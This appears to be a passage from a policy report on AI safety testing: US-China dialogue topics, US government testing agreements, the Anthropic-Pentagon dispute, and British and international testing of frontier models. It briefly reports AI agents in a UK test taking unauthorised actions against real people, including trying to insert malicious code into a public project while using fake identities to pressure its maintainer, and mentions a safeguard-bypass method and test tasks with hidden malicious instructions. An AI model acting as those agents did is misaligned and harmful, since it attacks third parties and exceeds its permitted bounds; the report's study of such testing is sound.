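The same argument applies to misuse. In the interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), Kyle Chan warns that criminals and terrorists will look for whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. Strong safeguards on American models would do little good if a capable Chinese model had none. MacCarthy and Schonander add that almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them. Keeping safeguards on such models is an unsolved problem, and both countries would gain from solving it.

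But a safer rival may also take more risks. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. The United States declined to share permissive action links with Pakistan partly because officials feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

Sharing a safety method could lead to more AI accidents if it encourages a rival to use AI more widely. Suppose a rival runs AI in ten critical systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, so the expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year. A shared safety method cuts the chance to 1%, but the rival now trusts AI enough to use it in 30 systems, and the expected number rises to 0.3. In this example, sharing reduces expected accidents only if the rival uses AI in fewer than 20 systems.

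The nuclear precedent also has limits. Early permissive action links were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technologies required closer technical cooperation and much more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Many AI safety methods probably resemble the more complex technologies.

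Which argument is stronger depends on the topic. The fear that a rival will catch up is most persuasive as a reason to withhold training methods and techniques that draw out hidden abilities. Warnings and procedures add little to a rival's capabilities, so the fear of accidents is most persuasive as a reason to share them. RAND reaches much the same position and recommends starting with risk-management procedures and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025, when RAND was writing, required some form of it, while American policymakers were still debating how to do it.

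### Proposed topics for the United States and China

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal experts to find topics on which the two countries already agree. The researchers read the documents in their original languages and coded 430 passages. Agreement was strong on the risks that systems are unreliable and that users know too little about them. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies and outside experts. It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, evaluations and adversarial testing, which is close to red teaming.

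American and Chinese approaches differ even in some areas of moderate overlap. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the test was how much a model would add to a weapon-maker's abilities compared with sources such as the internet. CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. An American and a Chinese official could agree to discuss "chemical risks" and have quite different tests in mind. The comparison is also becoming dated, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from Biden's order, which his successor has since rescinded.

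More recent lists respond to the talks that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold in May 2026. In the interview with Hass, published before that summit, Chan suggested voluntary safety guidelines with shared definitions of high-risk uses, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also start with shared definitions, then add routine information sharing, procedures for reporting incidents, and joint reviews after incidents. They want industry representatives in the working groups. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts compare how they test for and reduce a few risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would exclude export controls and any pressure on China to restrict open-source models.

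The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, went further and urged the two governments to discuss loss of control over AI and steps to slow its development. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. Such limits would be arms control, which MacCarthy and Schonander think governments should consider only after smaller exchanges have restored some trust.

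The lists overlap most on shared definitions of risk and on exchanging information instead of bargaining over limits. Several also include testing practices and the misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent endorsed part of this in November 2026, saying he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported.

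These lists fit poorly with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues. Cooperation against cyberattacks and biological weapons attracts political support because both countries fear them, but tests for these risks are among the most sensitive material a company holds. The two sides could still compare procedures, such as who tests a model, at what stage, and who can delay its release, without sharing the tests. Chan's proposal to share examples of attempted misuse needs similar care. Criminals already know the methods they use, so describing one usually reveals less than describing a red team's unpublished discovery. But the rival government may not know the method, and a prompt that still works should not be shared until the developer has blocked it.

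Most of these proposals come from Americans. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda and that the United States has therefore shaped many of the proposed topics. The two governments may also want different scopes. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off.

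The leaders have also discussed military AI, which is not on MacCarthy and Schonander's short list. After the November summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a statement is easy to share because it discloses nothing technical, but for the same reason it gives neither side a way to check that the other is keeping to it.

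## Agreeing on tests between a company and its own government

American officials have relied on developers' consent to test frontier models before vouching for them abroad. The main testing body, run by the Commerce Department, opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

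The centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the announcement as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In it, the centre reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased at the time.

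### What an agreement has to settle

A testing agreement needs to define which models it covers. CAISI's agreements allow tests both before and after release, which matters because a developer may keep changing a model after the public starts using it. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 instead defines coverage by capability. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The three agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". But a threshold based on cyber abilities could miss a model whose main danger is biological, and a developer may not know before the test whether its next model will be covered.

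The tests also have to cover AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of booking a flight. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process, which testers will miss if they check only the booking. The agreement should therefore give testers a record of every step.

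Testers want a model early enough for the developer to fix what they find, but a very early version may differ from the one the public gets. Delaying release also costs the developer sales. A May draft of Trump's order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In BGR's reading, those days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", so the public might have to wait longer. These partners receive the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

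The agreement must also specify whether testers receive the model with its safeguards. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISSI versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Suppose a model gives useful help with 60 out of 100 dangerous requests when its safeguards are off, and with 2 when they are on. Testers need the unprotected version because the model would otherwise seem nearly harmless, although a thief who copied the weights might be able to train the safeguards away. They also need the protected version to find out whether the safeguards work.

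If a test runs on the company's own computers, the model's weights stay there, but the company may be able to see the questions. The May agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or of their own networks. But the developer's staff who lack security clearances may not learn exactly why a model did badly, which makes the problem harder to fix.

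Several agencies may see what the testers find. Evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's work, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from different agencies. A biological weapons specialist can notice things that a software engineer would miss. But each additional person who sees the findings could leak them, and some may work for departments that buy from the company or can restrict it.

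The two sides also need to agree in advance on what happens after a bad result. NIST describes the agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to block a release, but the government has other powers. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were under export controls until the Commerce Department lifted them in June. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, treats those controls as a case of the administration deeming a model unsafe for release. A company that cannot predict whether a bad score will lead to private advice or an export ban has a reason to hand over as little as possible. The two sides could agree to start with private feedback, a fix and a second test, and to involve other agencies only if the danger passes a stated level.

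Either side needs a way to leave. The agreement should specify how much notice to give, what happens to copies of the model, and how long confidentiality lasts. The renegotiation of the 2024 agreements shows that a company cannot count on the terms to survive a change of administration. A company might also leave without outsiders noticing. If it had to announce its withdrawal, other governments could give more weight to its continued participation.

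### What each side gains

The government learns what a model can do before criminals and foreign users can use it, and can prepare its own systems. The company gets help from testers who may know things about weapons that the company could not lawfully learn itself. It also gets a main point of contact in Washington and can better answer customers who ask about safety.

In June 2026 OpenAI lobbied for the centre, CAISSI, to have more resources and responsibilities, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

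A rival government learns nothing from a test it cannot see. Even a hostile government would want to test its companies' best models in private, if only to find out what weapons they might provide. NIST lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements, and an official in Beijing could reasonably read that as intelligence-gathering. A government gives better evidence of good intentions when it lets outsiders see that its testers found a danger and the developer dealt with it.

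### The framework that the White House kept to itself

The June order also required a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House finished by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relayed reporting by Axios. Its terms were expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, and protection against theft and leaks by insiders. But on 4 August, shortly before a White House briefing, those three companies and Meta had still not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way, but noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without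 knowing the terms.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but a foreign government can learn little from one favourable comment by the company under review.

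The White House has a legitimate reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because publishing them could help an attacker. Homeland Security News Wire accepts that argument for the sensitive parts but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. If those stay secret, outsiders may suspect that political connections determined whether a company passed. The official whom tportal quotes, via Axios, defended secrecy more broadly, saying that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

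Much of the information that would reassure other governments is not sensitive. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish which version of a model they tested, when they tested it, which types of danger they tested for, and whether they had access to a version without safeguards. They could also state whether the developer changed anything before release. A hostile government could publish a false account, but company staff who knew what had happened might contradict it.

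### The September accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the September Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In November, the Associated Press noted that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies.

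Developers had already begun to make their own promises. On 12 September Amodei called for embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside a company, and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop over months, whereas a government review may last 30 days or less. They might notice, for example, that managers had overruled a safety team.

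But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them. In the same report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what role is left for government testers if the largest companies set up their own evaluations. One answer is that only the government can bring classified knowledge or speak for the country to other states. Outside evaluators could still check the government's account, as long as they may publish their conclusions and the company cannot dismiss them for doing so.

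### How independent CAISSI is

In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on what models could do while the government put Trump's order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times report. White House officials also told it to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. The centre kept testing models internally.

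CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April, the White House asked its director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. The agency receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

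According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. On 8 November, the Associated Press cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

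Critics fear that the White House could now alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the three officials were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

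The Associated Press reported fears about what might happen to CAISSI's findings but cited no finding that the White House had changed. The possibility of such changes still matters to other governments, because if they think CAISSI would call a politically favoured model safe whatever the tests showed, they will learn nothing when it does. Publishing reports again would help, because outside experts could then look for mistakes and omissions.

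### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was fighting one part of the government in court while it submitted models to another. It had signed its contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used its Claude models on classified systems, reportedly including in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relayed Al Jazeera.

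The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. He issued the formal decision on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing it publicly, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The label lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

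The Pentagon says it cannot depend on a model that might refuse an order. It presented evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation.

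Anthropic says the Pentagon used laws meant for hostile suppliers to punish it for its public stance on AI safety. Some of the facts support the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government users, after deployment. The government also kept using ClaudeGov after declaring Anthropic a risk. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that Hegseth had decided first and found the reasons later. They also argued that developers cannot keep their safety promises if the Pentagon may exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes.

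The courts have split, largely because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California rejected the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product. The majority held that the law requires no hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought that, like the first, it required malicious intent. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because contract talks had failed, not because of Anthropic's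 public statements, and that its failure to follow a mandatory procedure was a harmless error.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers such requests generally unlikely to succeed but thinks this one has a better chance than most. The exclusion remains in force unless a court or the Pentagon changes it.

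The Pentagon said that it would not let a supplier rule out a lawful use. It did not say that it planned to build autonomous weapons with Claude. Even so, the case gives a rival the same reason to doubt American companies' limits on military use that the export controls gave it to doubt those companies' promises about access.

### Tester, customer and punisher

The dispute was about a sales contract, and CAISSI's tests played no reported part in it. But the appeals court's reasoning gives developers cause to be careful about what they tell testers. The majority accepted a model's refusals and a company's remarks about its own terms as evidence of a security risk, and a good tester collects that kind of information.

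Suppose a developer has found a flaw in its model. Telling the testers would bring help worth 5 and take staff time worth 1. If the testers can only give advice, the developer gains 4 by telling them. But if the news might also reach an office that can shut the developer out of business worth 100, the developer does better to stay silent unless the chance of losing that business is below 4%. At 10%, it would expect to lose 6 by telling them. The gap between the possible loss and the value of the help may be larger in practice, because Anthropic says that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, and a centre with $10 million a year can't offer help on that scale.

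US government bodies have overlapping roles in AI. The Commerce Department houses CAISSI and also controls exports of the models that CAISSI tests. The NSA, which helps set the classified threshold for frontier models, is part of the Defense Department, which has both bought Claude and excluded it. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to direct AI policy. Companies have mixed interests too. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August, while the White House was working with technology firms on secret safety measures, the largest of those firms were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts.

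Some overlap between the government's roles is defensible. A military buyer has to know whether a product will work in an emergency, and companies can easily ignore a tester whose findings never have consequences. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a single US agency crashes the cars, publishes the data and sets the standards. Carmakers tolerate this partly because they know the test in advance and can see how their competitors did. The government cannot publish every AI test, so it needs stronger barriers between its roles.

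The most useful safeguard would be a rule against officials using safety test results in contract disputes, except in cases of immediate danger. Staff who negotiate purchases should see only an agreed summary of the results. Before imposing a penalty, the government should state its criteria and hear the company's reply. CAISI would also be harder to pressure if its director had a fixed term and Congress gave it a secure budget and a legal right to publish.

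A testing agreement alone cannot create most of these protections. CAISI can promise to keep a result confidential, but it cannot stop Hegseth from excluding a company on other evidence. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the September ruling may turn a tool meant for hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. Unless the full court overturns that ruling, reliably separating the agency that tests companies from the officials who can punish them would probably require an act of Congress.

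## Extending tests to allied governments

When American officials test a model and don't share the results, allied governments learn little more than rivals do. Several allied governments have set up their own testing bodies. The best funded, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has tested many of the leading American models, often before their public release. Events in September 2026 showed that Britain could easily lose this access.

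### Why an ally wants its own results

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the target administrator credential in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

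The test had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. A configuration error also gave them a better starting position than the testers intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, acted on the result immediately. It told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix known flaws within hours, not days. It also thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

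American testers might have found the same abilities, but they know British networks less well than the NCSC does and do not advise British hospitals or councils. An ally with its own results can also check whether the home government's testers missed something or went easy on a favoured company, and it can test models that the home government has no special interest in. In February 2025 the British government told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from" and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

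### What a company risks

A second tester adds to the risk that secrets will leak, and it may publish findings the company would have preferred to keep private. On 28 September, for example, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The tester can also lose control of the model. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that UK AISI ran 122 times in July with seven models. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access open. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer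 refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI stopped the test within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It acknowledges that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system for monitoring the runs live. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took the actions, but under conditions UK AISI had chosen. A company could reasonably require live monitoring and restricted internet use as conditions of access, and agree beforehand who would inform any victims and who would speak to the press.

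### How UK AISI obtains models

UK AISI cannot demand access to models, so it relies on developers to supply them under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. In return, skilled testers attack the developers' models and may find weaknesses before criminals do. In February 2026, for example, the institute published an automated method for bypassing the safeguards of the best-defended models. It also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

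Press reports and UK AISI's list of publications show much of what the institute tested in 2026. The dates below are when the work became public, and some of the tests took place after a model's release.

| Date | Model | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Much better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks |
| Spring | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks |
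| July | Kimi K3, a Chinese model | Behind leading American closed models in cyber ability; tested jointly with the US centre |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks in simulations |
| October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Testing under way |
| December | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy |

The government does not publish a full list. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This policy protects the companies' launch plans, but it also means outsiders may not notice when a company stops taking part.

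### The dispute of autumn 2026

Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. Such a ban would exclude a British tester even in an American office. It was probably the export control on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the Commerce Department lifted on 30 June. Less than four weeks after that decision, UK AISI was running Mythos 5.

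On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners and did not give it to UK AISI. Eight days later, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

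The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to every American developer. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Financial Times report, based on British officials, of signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

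On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the American explanation that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

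That last claim and UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra can both be true if American testers went first, though they seem to conflict. Bloomberg nevertheless described the request as a change of policy.

The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. Officials played down the likely effect. The timing was awkward because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York two days before the Politico story and used the trip to promote UK AISI as a leader in AI safety.

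Both governments had a point. A model that finds unknown flaws in software endangers American networks until someone fixes those flaws, and every additional organisation with the model is another possible source of a leak. UK AISI's July incident supports that caution, although the reported American explanation did not mention it. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software and also need time to prepare. Securing American systems first leaves an ally exposed for longer if a thief obtains the model or a rival builds a similar one.

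On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request after lobbying by Narayan. Reuters, whose report ran in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), received no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access and that UK AISI was already testing Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

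UK AISI appears to have kept its access since then, at least to OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It is less clear whether UK AISI still has access to Anthropic's models. It published more research on Mythos 5 on 23 October, but had published no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 by late that month. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI plans to try the Zero Energy test on other companies' models.

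### How access can disappear without a breach

As far as the public record shows, nobody broke an agreement in September. Anthropic had shared its earlier models voluntarily and could decline to share the next one. The White House made a request, not an order. Britain had no right to continued access, though it had done nothing to forfeit it.

A request from the White House can be hard for a company to refuse, because the US government controls exports of the company's models and buys its products. Anthropic was also already in court over its exclusion from Pentagon work. The British agreements therefore depend on the US government, even if it has not signed them. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes provided for joint tests and shared access to models, but it did not prevent the request.

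An allied government may not know who is responsible for a delay. If the British officials who spoke to the Financial Times saw only a company turning protectionist, they may have missed Washington's role. If the White House had openly told London that it wanted to go first, and for how long, the two governments could have argued about the length of the delay without first having to find out what caused it.

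Lobbying worked, but the Telegraph's report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. On 22 September alone, within that period, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three new models between them. Narayan was cautious, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Dependence could also make a tester less frank, since UK AISI needs the goodwill of both the companies and Washington. It published its unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's story, which is some evidence against this worry, but a foreign reader can't tell whether it holds other findings back.

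The dispute also affects what Beijing can infer from British tests of American models. Before September, it might have doubted that the White House had any say in them. It now knows that Washington can interrupt the tests, so continued access shows that Washington permits them. That permission is weak evidence of peaceful intentions towards China, because even an aggressive American government might let a close ally help find faults in American models. Published British findings are more useful to Beijing, since a foreign government that reports dangerous behaviour in an American model is unlikely to be advertising for the company.

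### A treaty, a fixed order or joint tests

A treaty could give Britain a right to test models, so that withdrawing access would at least breach it. The treaty would also need backing in American law, because a promise between governments does not by itself oblige a company to hand over a model. The politics are unfavourable, as Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September. Burnham still wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists independent checks on developers among its four aims. That principle could help British testers, but it does not yet give any government a right of access to a model.

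A fixed order of testing would be easier to obtain because American officials want to go first. The two governments could agree that US testers have a model for a set number of days, after which the company may give it to UK AISI unless Washington objects in writing. If a company had a finished model 40 days before release and American officials used the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows, the British would have ten. That would be enough to run a test they had already built, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took under two days, but it might not leave the developer time to fix a serious flaw. The agreement should therefore let US testers warn their British counterparts of urgent findings during the first 30 days.

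When two governments test a model jointly, neither has to wait for the other to finish. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results in November 2024. They published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 a month later. In a joint test, each side can see how the other reached its results, and the company has to support one exercise instead of two. But an American official who fears that sharing a model is dangerous will object to a joint test as much as to a separate test by an ally. The institutes' joint work on Kimi K3 in July 2026 was politically easier because the model's weights were public. Neither government needed a company's permission, and no American secret was at stake.

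The fixed order looks like the best first step. It would make a refusal visible, though it would not stop a determined White House from refusing. It could also include joint tests whenever both governments wanted them. A treaty would offer more protection, but it would probably come too late for the models companies are building now.

### The network of government institutes

Other allies cannot count on Britain's access, but they can still agree on how to test. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*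 that Britain led the calls to drop the old name and that the head of the South Korean institute saw the change as a realignment of priorities.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third joint test, which dealt with AI agents. The list of participants includes every founding member except the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

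The tasks on fraud and leaks show how members can share the work. Members gathered 158 tasks, half on each risk, mainly from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. National teams translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Mandarin. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were innocent requests, but either a file contained a hidden malicious instruction or the wording was unclear and could lead the agent to send private data to the wrong person. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task, but failed if it refused a harmless one.

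Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. Human reviewers then assessed the results, with two main measures:

- pass rate = tasks that people marked as a pass ÷ all tasks
- discrepancy rate = tasks on which the human and the judging model disagreed ÷ tasks that the human could assess

If human graders passed 60 of 100 tasks and a judging model disagreed with them on 20, the pass rate would be 60% and the discrepancy rate 20%. A high discrepancy rate would be a reason for governments not to rely on that model, particularly in a language that few of their staff can read.

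The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models, and Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters. Few public tests for agents existed, so the teams had to turn questions written for chatbots into tasks. Translating the agents' software tools was harder than translating the instructions, because programmers in different countries mix English and their own language in different ways. The tools only simulated actions such as sending money, which made the test less realistic but avoided the kind of real-world harm that UK AISI risked a year later.

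The network was still active in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the United States as one of the network's ten members. The network had just finished its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable between institutes. Members plan more guidance, especially on AI agents. In a related paper, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold weapons-related questions and working attacks.

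Shared testing methods let one government understand another's results, but they do not give it access to a model to test. On 30 November Burnham offered to open UK AISI's expertise to other countries. Any country that accepts will depend on Britain's access to unreleased American models, and that access depends on Washington.

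## Protecting trade secrets and model security during outside checks

A developer that lets outsiders test its models may lose secrets to them, whether the testers come from its own government, an ally or a rival. That risk justifies caution, but a developer can also use it as an excuse to refuse testing. Technical and legal protections reduce the risk, and a developer's response to them helps show whether its concerns are genuine.

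### What a developer could lose

| At risk | What a competitor could do with it | What a hostile state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run or copy the model without paying to develop it | Run the model without safeguards, for example in cyberattacks |
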